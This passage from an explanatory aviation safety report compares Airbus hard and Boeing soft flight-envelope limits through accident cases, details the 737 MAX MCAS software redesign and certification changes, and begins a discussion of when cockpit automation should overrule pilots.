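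The BEA thought the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus cite this as evidence against the radiation theory, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers. But both explanations could be true, because corrupted data in one ELAC could have triggered the switch to the other. The BEA's brief notice does not establish whether the switchover caused the pitch-down or helped end it.

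If Airbus is right, three accurate vanes would not have prevented the event. Comparing sensors can only remove errors in their readings, so a computer that corrupts the data afterward needs its own safeguards.

### How the false commands compare with MCAS

The table sets the four Airbus flights beside the two MAX accidents:

| Flight | False command | How it ended | Height | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
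| Qantas 72 | Up to 10 degrees of elevator for about 2 seconds, then up to 6 degrees for about 3 | By itself | 37,000 feet. Lost 690 feet, then 400 | 119 injured, 12 seriously |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Continuous nose-down command | Crew held the aircraft level, then turned off one air data reference | Near the top of its climb. Lost 4,000 feet | None recorded |
| XL Airways 888T | None. The protection failed to act | Crew did not recover from the stall | Low, on approach | 7 deaths |
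| JetBlue 1230 | Pitch-down for 4 to 5 seconds | Autopilot corrected it | 35,000 feet. Lost about 100 feet | 22 minor injuries |
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer per activation, repeated | Neither crew regained lasting control | A few thousand feet | 346 deaths |

Injuries are a poor measure of how far an aircraft departed from its path. JetBlue 1230 lost about 100 feet and 22 people were hurt, while Lufthansa 1829 lost 4,000 feet without a recorded injury. How suddenly the aircraft moves and whether people are wearing seat belts can affect injuries more than the total height lost.

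The Qantas computers kept the captain's stick from affecting the pitch for almost two seconds, whereas pulling the MAX's column always moved the elevators. But the Qantas elevators responded normally again once the false AoA value had decayed. MCAS left the stabilizer wherever it had moved it, so the MAX pilots still had to remove the nose-down trim after each command ended.

Lufthansa 1829 is closer to the MAX accidents because the false command persisted and the crew had to find a way to disconnect it. The Lufthansa crew restored normal handling by turning off one reference, while the Ethiopian crew could not turn the trim wheel after using the MAX's cutout switches. But the Lufthansa pilots had almost an hour to find the remedy and received advice during the flight. Lion Air 610 was in the air for less than 12 minutes and Ethiopian 302 for about six. The Lufthansa crew's success does not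 show that they would have found the right switch that quickly.

They also had height to spare. The Ethiopian crew were only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they cut power to the trim motor, so a loss of 4,000 feet would have been fatal in any aircraft.

Part of this difference in height came from the design. Below 500 feet, the A330's AoA protection acts only if the high value lasts at least two seconds, but the computers reject a unit whose reading is wrong for more than one second. Spikes like those on Qantas 72 therefore could not trigger the protection at that height. The function that supplied the other 6 degrees of elevator works only above Mach 0.65, with the flaps and landing gear retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did not respond. MCAS had no comparable safeguard near the ground once the flaps were up.

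These safeguards do not cover every fault. If two vanes on an Airbus stuck at the same falsely high angle soon after takeoff, the protection could lower the nose when the aircraft had little height to recover. None of the four Airbus flights involved that situation, so they do not show how a crew would cope with it.

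## Is there evidence that hard or soft limits are safer?

Airliners with envelope protection lose control much less often than older designs, but no known study isolates the effect of hard or soft limits on fatal accidents. In flight tests that compared the two, neither had a clear advantage in avoiding terrain. The pilots got more consistent results with hard limits but preferred soft ones. Advocates on each side also overstate how strongly the accidents they cite support their case.

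### Loss-of-control rates

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides airliners into four generations. Generation 4 consists of fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the A320 in 1988. Generation 3, which dates from 1980, has electronic displays and flight management computers but mostly conventional controls. Over the lives of the two generations, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91 percent lower in generation 4 than in generation 3.

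Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives a similar figure, 89 percent, for loss-of-control accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair. Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade.

An earlier count gives similar evidence. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire aircraft then stalled and crashed, XL Airways 888T and Air France 447, but in both cases sensor failures had stopped the protection from working properly.

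Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since all the airliners it now builds are in generation 4. But it took its accident data from official reports and industry databases, so the bigger problem is that the generations differ in other ways, including the airlines and routes they fly. Generation 3 includes aging types such as the MD-80 and the 737 Classic, which preceded the NG, and its average covers flights in the 1980s, when training and other safety equipment were different. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the long-term improvement.

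Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much these other differences matter. Stall and bank limits do little to keep an aircraft on a runway, yet the rate of fatal runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) was 60 percent lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. If the other differences also reduced the rate of loss-of-control accidents by 60 percent, they would have brought it down to 40 percent of the generation 3 rate. The actual figure was 9 percent, which is about 78 percent lower still. This estimate is crude, partly because fly-by-wire may also help pilots land more accurately, but it suggests that envelope protection has a real benefit, even if the full 91 percent reduction overstates it.

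### Why the rates cannot separate hard limits from soft ones

Generation 4 includes the hard-limited Airbus models, Boeing's soft-limited 777 and 787, and Embraer's E-Jets, whose fly-by-wire system Niedermeier and Lambregts describe as simple, with little or no stability augmentation. The 91 percent figure therefore compares newer aircraft with older ones and does not show which type of limit is safer.

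Separating the models would not help much, because fatal loss of control is now so rare. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, 79 percent of them by Airbus models. The other 4.4 million flights were divided among the 777, the 787, the E-Jets and two smaller fleets. Suppose the true rate with hard limits is one fatal loss of control per 100 million flights. At that rate, the non-Airbus models together would have one about every 23 years, or about every 11 years if their rate were twice as high. A decade without one would be unsurprising in either case.

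Data from a single year provide even less evidence. The airline association IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents on any type of aircraft in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

The definitions also exclude some of the harm that a protection system could do. Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if its main cause was a system failure, including one that results from the design. By this definition, a crash caused by a false command from a hard limit would belong in a different category, as would the two MAX accidents. The statistics also leave out flights without paying passengers or cargo, such as XL Airways 888T. The loss-of-control rate is a reasonable measure of how often protection fails to prevent pilots from losing control, but not of how often protection itself causes an accident.

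### Flight tests of terrain escape

The Air Line Pilots Association compared hard and soft limits in real aircraft in the late 1990s. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes the tests, which used an Airbus A330-200 in Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 in Seattle. The pilots flew simulated escapes from terrain, as they would after a ground proximity warning, and tried different ways of pulling up.

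Neither design had a distinct advantage in tests that measured what the aircraft could do with a fixed control input, such as pulling the stick fully back. In tests where pilots adjusted their pull to reach a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 allowed higher pitch rates and loads, which shortened the time spent below the starting altitude but did not necessarily reduce the height lost.

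The tests also supported Airbus's advice to pull fully back at once. In the A330, this gave better and more consistent results than raising the nose at 3 degrees per second, the usual technique on conventional aircraft. It did not increase the risk of exceeding the aircraft's limits and required no special training. None of the US airlines flying these Airbus models had been following this advice, because they did not consider it prudent. A more aggressive pull also generally worked better on the 777, so part of the benefit came from the technique rather than the hard limit.

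The evaluation team nevertheless preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this a subjective judgment, based on the possibility that pilots would need the aircraft's full aerodynamic performance in a situation its designers had not foreseen. As an alternative, the team suggested hard limits with a quick way to switch them off.

The association had already argued for giving pilots full authority, so its results in favor of the A330 are more convincing than its preference for the 777. But the two aircraft differed in much more than their limits, including their control laws and the type of control the pilot held. The tests also could not reproduce the surprise of a real warning. They are good evidence about how the maneuver works, but only indirect evidence about how many crashes either design would prevent.

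### When would exceeding the load limit help?

Rogers mainly argues that pilots should have an override because, although a load above 3.8 g may damage the aircraft, its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact." John Lauber of Airbus replied in Aviation Today that pilots lose less height by pulling the stick fully back on an Airbus than by controlling the maneuver manually. The computers find the best available angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply takeoff thrust.

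A simple calculation shows when each argument matters. If an aircraft is descending at an angle γ and the pilot holds a load factor n, the height it loses before leveling off is approximately:

h = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

This assumes that the speed V stays constant and that the load builds up instantly. The table applies it to a steep dive and a typical shallow descent:

| Load factor | Height lost in a 30-degree dive at 350 knots | Height lost in a 3-degree descent at 280 knots |
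|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 930 feet | 6 feet |
| 3.8 g | 510 feet | 3 feet |
| 4.9 g | 370 feet | 2 feet |

In the steep dive, pulling 3.8 g instead of 2.5 g saves about 420 feet, which could be enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. But the aircraft loses nearly 300 feet every second, so a pilot who hesitates for a second and a half loses that advantage. An override would help a pilot who pulls hard immediately, while a hard limit would help one who would otherwise be too cautious. However, the pilots in the flight tests found that they could also pull abruptly in the 777 without fear of overstressing it.

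Rogers estimated the 4.9 g figure for a lightly loaded A320. The A320's structure has to withstand 3.8 g at its maximum takeoff weight of about 170,000 pounds, and the same total load corresponds to 4.9 g at 130,000 pounds. He acknowledges that no engineering analysis supports the estimate. A lighter aircraft does not necessarily have stronger engine mounts or a stronger tail, for example, so a pilot could not count on it withstanding 4.9 g.

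The load limit hardly matters in a shallow descent. Most aircraft that fly into terrain under control are not in a steep dive, so leveling off takes only a few feet of altitude. But they must also climb steeply enough to clear the ground ahead, which depends on thrust and angle of attack.

The case for a hard limit is stronger when an aircraft must climb to avoid terrain. Rogers cites the American Airlines Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. According to the accident report, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilots had held it exactly at the angle of attack that triggers the stick shaker. Holding that angle by hand is difficult because the speed, thrust and control forces keep changing. An Airbus holds a target angle automatically, while a 777 pilot has to follow a marker on the display. However, the maximum angle a hard limit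 allows is generally somewhat below the one that produces the most lift.

Upsets caused by another aircraft's wake are a better case for an override, since the wake may put the aircraft in an attitude its computers would have prevented. But giving pilots more authority can make such upsets worse. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe a 2010 experiment by the German aerospace center DLR, in which pilots met a simulated wake while landing an A330 by hand. Many made the disturbance worse with strong, abrupt inputs, even though they knew a wake might appear. Pilots with little fly-by-wire experience were especially likely to do this.

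The NTSB (1994) found a similar problem in a real aircraft without hard limits. In December 1992, a moderate gust upset a China Airlines MD-11 cruising at 33,000 feet near Japan. The pilots' excessive control inputs made the upset worse, and the aircraft lost parts of its elevators before landing safely in Anchorage. The agency attributed the upset mainly to the MD-11's light control forces at high altitude. This finding supports a soft limit, which makes the controls heavier, at least as much as it supports a hard limit.

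### Can pilots feel a hard limit?

One disadvantage of hard limits is that pilots may not notice when the computers start restricting them. The column on a 777 gets heavier, but an Airbus sidestick does not. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a research company, suggesting that increasing the force does not work well on controls that move only a short distance. Airbus may therefore have had little choice but to use hard limits with its sidestick.

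Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to combine the hard limit with some of the feel of a soft one. Their system uses forces on the sidestick to tell the pilot how close the aircraft is to its limits, while the computers still enforce those limits. *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, by van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, describes a test in which professional pilots flew a model of the A320 in the university's Simona research simulator.

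An early design signaled the limits by vibrating the stick asymmetrically. According to *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection*, it showed a potential benefit for training but did not improve pilots' performance in the first emergency they encountered. This is a significant weakness, because an airline pilot may meet such an emergency only once.

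The researchers then designed feedback that changed the stick's stiffness or position to guide the pilot away from the limit on first use. They tested it with 36 active private pilots, who flew a demanding series of climbs and descents and encountered windshear, a sudden change in the wind.

These experiments tested ways to communicate a hard limit. They did not compare hard and soft limits, because the pilots could not push through the boundary in any version. They also used simulators and private pilots, who do not have the training or experience of an airline crew. But they show that letting pilots feel a limit is a separate design choice from letting them override it, so an Airbus could add that feedback and keep its hard limits.

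### China Airlines 006: did exceeding the limit save the aircraft?

Supporters of soft limits cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985, as a case where a crew had to exceed the design load to survive. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) only weakly supports this claim.

The aircraft was at 41,000 feet on autopilot when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the nose to the right, but the autopilot could correct only with the ailerons and spoilers, not the rudder. The captain concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled further right and dropped into cloud. The horizon on his display turned vertical, and he thought the instrument had failed.

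He pulled back on the column as the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, and by his account it then slowed to between 80 and 100 knots, below its stall speed of about 155. He lowered the nose, and it exceeded the maximum speed again. The flight engineer felt loads so great that he could not lift his arms.

The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. At its speed of 180 knots, the stall formula gives a maximum of (180/155)², or about 1.35 g, so a 2.5 g limit would not have restricted him at that point. He would have needed about 245 knots to reach it.

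The earlier, harder pulls may have helped by curbing the dives, and with less load the aircraft might have come out of the cloud lower or faster. But one of those pulls took the aircraft far below its stall speed, which an Airbus angle-of-attack limit should prevent. The accident shows that a 747's structure can survive about 5 g, but not that the crew needed 5 g to survive.

It also does not prove Lauber's claim that an Airbus would have avoided the upset, although the bank limit would also have opposed the roll. The NTSB blamed the captain's failure to monitor his instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot, and more automation would not necessarily correct either problem.

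### US Airways 1549: did the limit spoil the landing?

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived. Supporters of hard limits point out that the limits let the captain fly slowly, close to the water, without stalling. Critics answer that the same limits kept him from raising the nose enough to soften the impact.

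The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) contains evidence for both sides. In the last 150 feet, the A320 was slow enough to activate its angle-of-attack protection. The captain began pulling back below 100 feet and held the stick fully back for the last 50. The FAA's summary of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states that the protection "inhibited the flare," the final raising of the nose before touchdown. The angle of attack still rose from about 8 degrees to 13, and the aircraft touched down at about 125 knots.

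A small difference in lift could have mattered. Pilots in the PPRuNe thread *NTSB Final Report on US Airways 1549* give the descent rate at touchdown as 750 feet per minute, or 12.5 feet per second. At that rate the last 50 feet take four seconds, and an extra 0.1 g of lift over those four seconds would have removed almost all of the descent rate. A gentler touchdown would have been valuable because the impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin.

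However, it is unclear whether the wing could have supplied that much extra lift as the aircraft slowed. According to the same thread, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed crews can normally select, which left little energy for a flare. In one of 12 simulator runs, an Airbus test pilot made an almost flat touchdown by arriving fast, leveling off just above the water and letting the aircraft slow. The same protection was active, so the approach speed probably mattered more than the limit.

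With a soft limit, the captain could have pulled harder and perhaps hit the water more gently, or he could have stalled at 50 feet. We can't tell from the accident which was more likely. The NTSB (2010) recommended that Airbus operators teach pilots more about how the protection behaves, which was sensible because the captain had pulled fully back and got less nose-up pitch than he commanded.

### Air France 447: protection that was no longer there

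Air France Flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked its airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers changed to alternate law, in which the angle-of-attack limit no longer applied. According to Niedermeier and Lambregts, the copilot repeatedly pulled back, the aircraft climbed and slowed, and the crew did not respond to the stall warning. The aircraft stalled, and the copilot was still mostly commanding nose-up as it fell.

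The hard limit was not active in this accident, so the accident does not show a hard limit failing to prevent a stall. Defenders of hard limits can argue that the same pull would have been harmless in normal law. But pilots also have to fly the aircraft in its backup modes, and a crew used to an aircraft that will not stall has to recognize quickly that it now can. The accident is consistent with the concern that hard limits leave pilots less prepared to fly without them, though a single crash cannot show that this happens in general.

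It also provides little evidence for soft limits, because the 777 loses its envelope protection in its backup modes too. The more important difference is in the trim. On the A330, the automatic trim kept working in alternate law and moved the stabilizer to its nose-up stop as the copilot pulled back, which made recovery harder. On the 777, automatic trim stops in the backup modes and the pilots have to move the stabilizer themselves. The 777's linked control columns would also have let the other pilot feel the copilot pulling. Both features are compatible with hard limits, so Airbus could have stopped the trim in alternate law without making its limits soft.

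Soft limits did not protect a 777 from bad data near Perth, Australia, in 2005. As the aircraft climbed through 38,000 feet, an accelerometer failed, and a software error caused the computers to start using another one that had failed earlier. The nose rose to nearly 20 degrees. The false data entered the basic control law, so no protection had to activate for the aircraft to pitch up. A pilot's ability to override a limit makes no difference to a fault of this kind, so comparing Airbus and Boeing accidents by their limits alone would miss it.

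## How was MCAS changed after the accidents?

Boeing kept MCAS but rewrote its software so that one faulty angle-of-attack (AoA) vane could no longer activate it. The new version compares the readings from both vanes and shuts MCAS down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It allows only one nose-down command each time the AoA rises too high, and it limits the trim so that the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone. The FAA approved the changes on November 18, 2020, 20 months after grounding the aircraft. A faulty vane can still trigger a false stick-shaker warning, and airlines have until October 2029 to fit the equipment that addresses this.

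### Comparing the two vanes

Each flight control computer now receives the readings of both vanes. Once the flaps are up, a function called the split vane monitor compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System shut down for the remainder of the flight. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light and the master caution come on, but the crew does not have to do anything.

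The FAA explains that Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on sensor tolerances and on the brief differences that airflow can cause between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower threshold would shut MCAS down unnecessarily, while a higher one would let it keep operating despite larger sensor errors. The AOA DISAGREE message still appears only when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees, so a vane that is 7 degrees off disables MCAS without triggering the message.

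When the readings agree to within 5.5 degrees, the software uses the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the vanes now read 4 and 8, it uses 4. This filters out noise from a vane that flutters around the true value. It also means that when the AoA is rising, the result follows the lower reading, so MCAS activates only when both vanes are above the threshold. Bergstra and Burgess had argued that a system meant only to improve the feel of the column should work this way.

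### One command per event

MCAS now activates only if the AoA rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. It cannot activate again until the AoA has dropped well below the threshold. Pressing the trim switches pauses MCAS but no longer resets it, so Boeing removed the five-second wait.

Suppose the stabilizer is at 5 units and MCAS may move it by up to 2.5. After MCAS has moved it 1.5 units, to 3.5, the pilot trims back up to 4.5. MCAS can then move it only 1 more unit, back to 3.5, and only if the AoA is still increasing. When the AoA falls, MCAS reverses that last unit and returns the stabilizer to 4.5, where the pilot had set it. In the original version, the pilot's input would have allowed MCAS another 2.5 units.

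A separate limit applies if MCAS activates repeatedly. If the stabilizer moves a set amount from its position at the first activation, the software shuts down both MCAS and Speed Trim. Boeing chose that amount so that pilots could hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect the limit to be needed, given the other changes.

Pulling back on the column still does not stop MCAS. But a second processor in the flight control computer must now confirm that the flaps are up and the autopilot is off before MCAS can bypass the column cutout.

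### Protection against computer and wiring faults

While reviewing the redesign, Boeing and the FAA found that an unlikely fault inside a flight control computer could also cause a runaway stabilizer by sending a false trim command. The pilots would have had to react in time to stop it.

The two flight control computers now check each other's trim commands. Each uses the same input data to calculate what the command should be. If the actual command differs from that calculation for a total of one second, the faulty computer can no longer trim the stabilizer. The stabilizer would move only about a quarter of a degree in that time, at 0.27 degrees per second.

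This check catches errors in a computer's calculations, such as the one Airbus suspects on JetBlue 1230. The comparison between the vanes has to catch a false vane reading, because both computers would use the same false value.

The review also found that some of the stabilizer's wires did not meet a 2007 rule on keeping wires apart. Boeing rerouted the wiring in 12 areas so that a short circuit could not drive the trim motor.

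### The Lion Air fault under the new software

The table shows how the new software would have responded to the miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610:

| Moment in the flight | What happened | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff roll | The vanes differed by 21 degrees | The same. The monitor is not yet active because the flaps are extended |
| Early climb | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreements | The same, with the AOA DISAGREE message as well |
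| 06:22:33, flaps up | MCAS moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8 | The monitor detects a difference of more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS and Speed Trim shut down |
| 06:25:27 to the end | 26 more MCAS commands | No MCAS commands |

The comparison between the vanes therefore stops the fault. If that comparison had failed, the next safeguard would probably have stopped the fault. The left vane had been reading high since before takeoff, so MCAS would not have activated unless the reading first dropped below the threshold and then rose above it.

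If that had happened, MCAS could have moved the stabilizer only once, by up to 2.5 degrees. The captain could have trimmed it back without triggering another MCAS command. He would still have had to fly with the stick shaker active and unreliable instruments, as the crew of Lion Air 043 did for the whole flight to Jakarta.

### What the new software still cannot handle

Two vanes that read falsely high by similar amounts would pass the comparison. If both readings crossed the threshold with the flaps up, MCAS would trim nose-down once, which is less dangerous than the continuous nose-down command on Lufthansa 1829. If both vanes froze at a low angle, MCAS would not activate when it should, and the control column would be lighter to pull than the rules allow.

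MCAS can also still depend on a single vane. If the air data unit marks one vane's signal as failed, MCAS keeps using the other without a second reading to compare. A false reading from the remaining vane could then activate MCAS once. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That is reasonable for unrelated faults, but ice or a flock of birds could damage both vanes.

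The crew might not know that MCAS is using only one vane, because the SPEED TRIM FAIL light does not come on until they check for stored cautions before descent. Shutting MCAS down would have been simpler, and the FAA's tests suggest it would have had little downside. In those tests, the MAX met the rules on stall behavior with or without MCAS, and could fly and land safely after the whole Speed Trim System failed. The FAA still required MCAS for the feel of the control column.

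The redesign removed the most dangerous consequence of a faulty angle-of-attack vane, but the larger remaining problem is that most of the confusion the fault causes in the cockpit is still there. One faulty vane still triggers the stick shaker on its side and distorts the airspeed and altitude shown to that pilot.

### New checklists and training

Boeing revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual. The runaway stabilizer checklist now applies when the stabilizer moves continuously "or in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions," which covers movement that stops and starts. Its memory steps now include controlling airspeed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. It includes a note that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn. These changes cover what the Ethiopian crew most needed to do, which was to reduce thrust and to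 trim fully before cutting power to the stabilizer trim motor.

Crews now turn to the unreliable airspeed checklist when they see an AOA DISAGREE or IAS DISAGREE message, or an ALT DISAGREE message if the airspeeds also disagree. Pilots can now identify the reliable airspeed without looking up tables. A revised step also makes sure that the transponder sends the correct altitude to air traffic control. The crew of Lion Air 610 had asked controllers for the aircraft's altitude.

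US airline pilots had to complete special training, including a session in a full flight simulator, before flying the MAX again. Boeing had opposed simulator training throughout the program but recommended it in January 2020. But the session was a one-time requirement, and moving from the NG to the MAX remained a Level B difference, as Boeing had wanted from the start.

Boeing and the FAA tested the new design by having four airline crews fly realistic failures in an engineering simulator. Each crew flew at least four of seven scenarios, which included a vane reading 40 degrees wrong and a vane breaking off during takeoff. Nobody told the crews which actions to take. The tests included the alerts that Boeing had left out of its original simulator tests.

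Four crews are a small sample. Even if half of all crews would mishandle a failure, all four would handle it correctly one time in 16. Pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union later broadened the evidence by evaluating the training and procedures at London Gatwick. The new software is a stronger safeguard because it does not rely on pilots responding quickly. The FAA concluded that no failure of the Speed Trim System now requires immediate action or exceptional skill.

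### Conditions for returning to service

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the emergency directive issued after the Lion Air accident. Before an existing MAX could carry passengers again, the FAA required its operator to:

- install the new flight control and display software;
- add the revised procedures to the flight manual;
- reroute the stabilizer trim wiring;
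- test both AoA sensors;
- make an operational readiness flight.

The sensor test used a fixture that holds the vane at known angles. The Denpasar station had lacked this fixture, but the alternative test available to its engineer should also have detected the error. In November 2018, Boeing and the NTSB tried the alternative test on a MAX with a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees off. With the vane centered, the computer showed −31.9 degrees, outside the permitted range of 5 degrees either side of zero. The sensor's manufacturer also added an independent final check to its repair manual to catch such an error before a sensor leaves the shop.

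Airlines can no longer dispatch a MAX with passengers if either flight control computer, the speed trim function or the SPEED TRIM FAIL light is not working. This limits how long an aircraft can fly with a detected sensor fault like the one that affected the Lion Air aircraft over several flights.

The FAA also took back work it had previously delegated. FAA staff made every finding of compliance on the redesign, which took them more than 60,000 hours. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), its own inspectors would examine each MAX built since the grounding before issuing an airworthiness certificate.

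### Europe, Canada and the false stick shaker

In its own safety review, EASA (2020) confirmed the FAA's finding that a single false high reading could activate the original MCAS. But when the European and Canadian regulators cleared the MAX in January 2021, they allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, a step the US procedures did not include.

Silencing the stick shaker on the faulty side removes a loud distraction that can last for the whole flight, and the shaker connected to the good vane can still warn of a real stall. But pilots might silence the wrong shaker, or spend time looking for a circuit breaker when they should be flying. The European and Canadian position is more convincing once the crew has identified the faulty side, because a shaker that never stops can't alert them to a real stall.

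European regulators also wanted a third source of AoA data. With only two vanes, the computers cannot identify and suppress false warnings. Boeing agreed to develop a third source after the MAX returned to service.

### A third value without a third vane

The third source is a calculation based on other instruments. Boeing has not described its method in detail, but the basic principle is simple. With the wings level and no vertical wind:

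α ≈ θ − γ

Here θ is the pitch and γ is the climb angle, whose sine is the vertical speed divided by the airspeed. An aircraft pitched 8 degrees up and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute at 250 knots has a climb angle of about 3.4 degrees, so its AoA is about 4.6 degrees. If the vanes read 5 and 26 degrees, the second is clearly wrong.

The calculation needs data that do not depend on the vanes, since a false AoA also distorts the airspeed and altitude readings. Inertial sensors can supply the pitch and vertical speed. Airspeed accuracy matters less, because an error of 10 knots changes this result by only about 0.1 degrees. Vertical gusts are a bigger problem, because they change the real AoA before the aircraft's path changes.

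A third value could also reveal that two vanes have frozen at the same wrong angle, but only if the software treats the disagreement as a possible vane fault. A simple majority vote would still accept the wrong angle from the two vanes.

### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the retrofit

US law made the new system compulsory. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, passed after the accidents, barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 27, 2022, unless they had a modern crew alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency. The smallest and largest MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not certified by that date. Congress lifted the deadline that month, but in return required a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings and an AoA system that does not rely only on the vanes.

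Ostrower (2026) reports in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that Boeing signed the MAX 7's type certificate on August 3, 2026, and that the last formal meeting on the MAX 10 was on October 16. The FAA certified the MAX 10 four days later. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) lists an "enhanced angle of attack sensor" among the improvements the FAA required, but Boeing (2026) calls it an enhanced AoA system, which better describes a calculated value.

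The MAX 10's approval triggered deadlines for updating the rest of the fleet. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 737s newly certificated from October 2027 must have the AoA and alerting improvements, and existing MAXs must have them by October 2029. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs by the end of September 2026. Airlines would have to update about 16 a week to finish those in three years, not counting aircraft delivered between then and the 2027 deadline. Until an airline updates its aircraft, a faulty vane can still produce the warnings that the accident crews faced, though not the repeated nose-down trim.

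### Changes to certification rules

The 2020 law also addressed how Boeing had assessed and described MCAS. A manufacturer that significantly changes an existing design must now assess how failures would affect the whole aircraft, assume realistic pilot response times and update the assessment if the design changes again. Boeing had not fully updated its MCAS assessment after the 2016 redesign. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Boeing says the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the law.

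In August 2024, the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments. It applies more consistent standards across an aircraft's systems and sets stricter limits on latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Those limits would matter for a backup sensor that had failed unnoticed. But the rule would not have corrected the central error in the MCAS assessment, because a hazard grade can still depend on what the manufacturer expects pilots to do.

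The NTSB's seven recommendations of 2019 dealt more directly with that problem. The table compares them with what followed:

| NTSB recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Reassess the MAX, taking all alerts into account | The FAA did this before the MAX returned to service |
| Reassess other US-certified airliners | In November 2020, the FAA was still planning this |
| Notify foreign regulators and encourage similar checks | The FAA gave the same answer as for other US airliners |
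| Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and build them into the rules | In 2020, the FAA deferred both steps to future research. The new law requires realistic response times but does not supply a test method |
| Set standards for systems that help pilots find the underlying fault, and require them on airliners | The FAA deferred both steps to future research. The MAX improvements cover only one aircraft family |

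The first recommendation is complete. The four recommendations in the last two rows remain open in substance. Neither the 2024 rule nor the MAX retrofit provides a proven way to predict how pilots will respond to several alerts at once, and neither requires every airliner to help its crew find the cause. In 2020, the FAA said it would consider these recommendations in an overall plan for research and possible rule changes.

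## When is an automated system justified in overruling its operator?

An automated system is justified in overruling its operator when failing to intervene would probably do more harm than intervening by mistake. That depends on how likely the system is to be right and how much damage each kind of mistake would do. MCAS failed on both counts because it acted on a single angle-of-attack vane, and because a false activation could destroy the aircraft while a missed one would have done little harm.

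### Who should have the final say?

Aviation has traditionally given the pilot final authority. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum (Billings, 1991), gave designers guidelines for building automation around the people who use it, on the principle that pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for safety and must therefore be in command. Billings's later book, *Aviation Automation*, linked the main problems of cockpit automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. MCAS was fairly simple, but it had the other three problems. It was coupled to the instruments and the stall warning through a shared vane, it acted without a command from the pilots, and no message identified it.

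Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, doubts that the pilot should always have the final say. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), he calls the principle reasonable but argues that operators can be tired, overloaded or short of time. He cites the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people need help most when they are least able to ask for it.

Inagaki describes the division of authority with a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 and above, it acts first and informs the human afterward, if at all. In his view, any system at level 6 or above breaks the rule that the human has final authority.

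His example of level 6 is a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control. MCAS belongs at level 7 or above because it moved the stabilizer without first giving the pilot a chance to veto. Trimming against MCAS also prepared it to activate again, whereas pulling up hard keeps the combat system from intervening.

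The MAX's pilots remained responsible for the flight, even though they did not know about a software function that could take control of the plane's pitch. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett sees a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation rules.

### A takeoff with two seconds to decide

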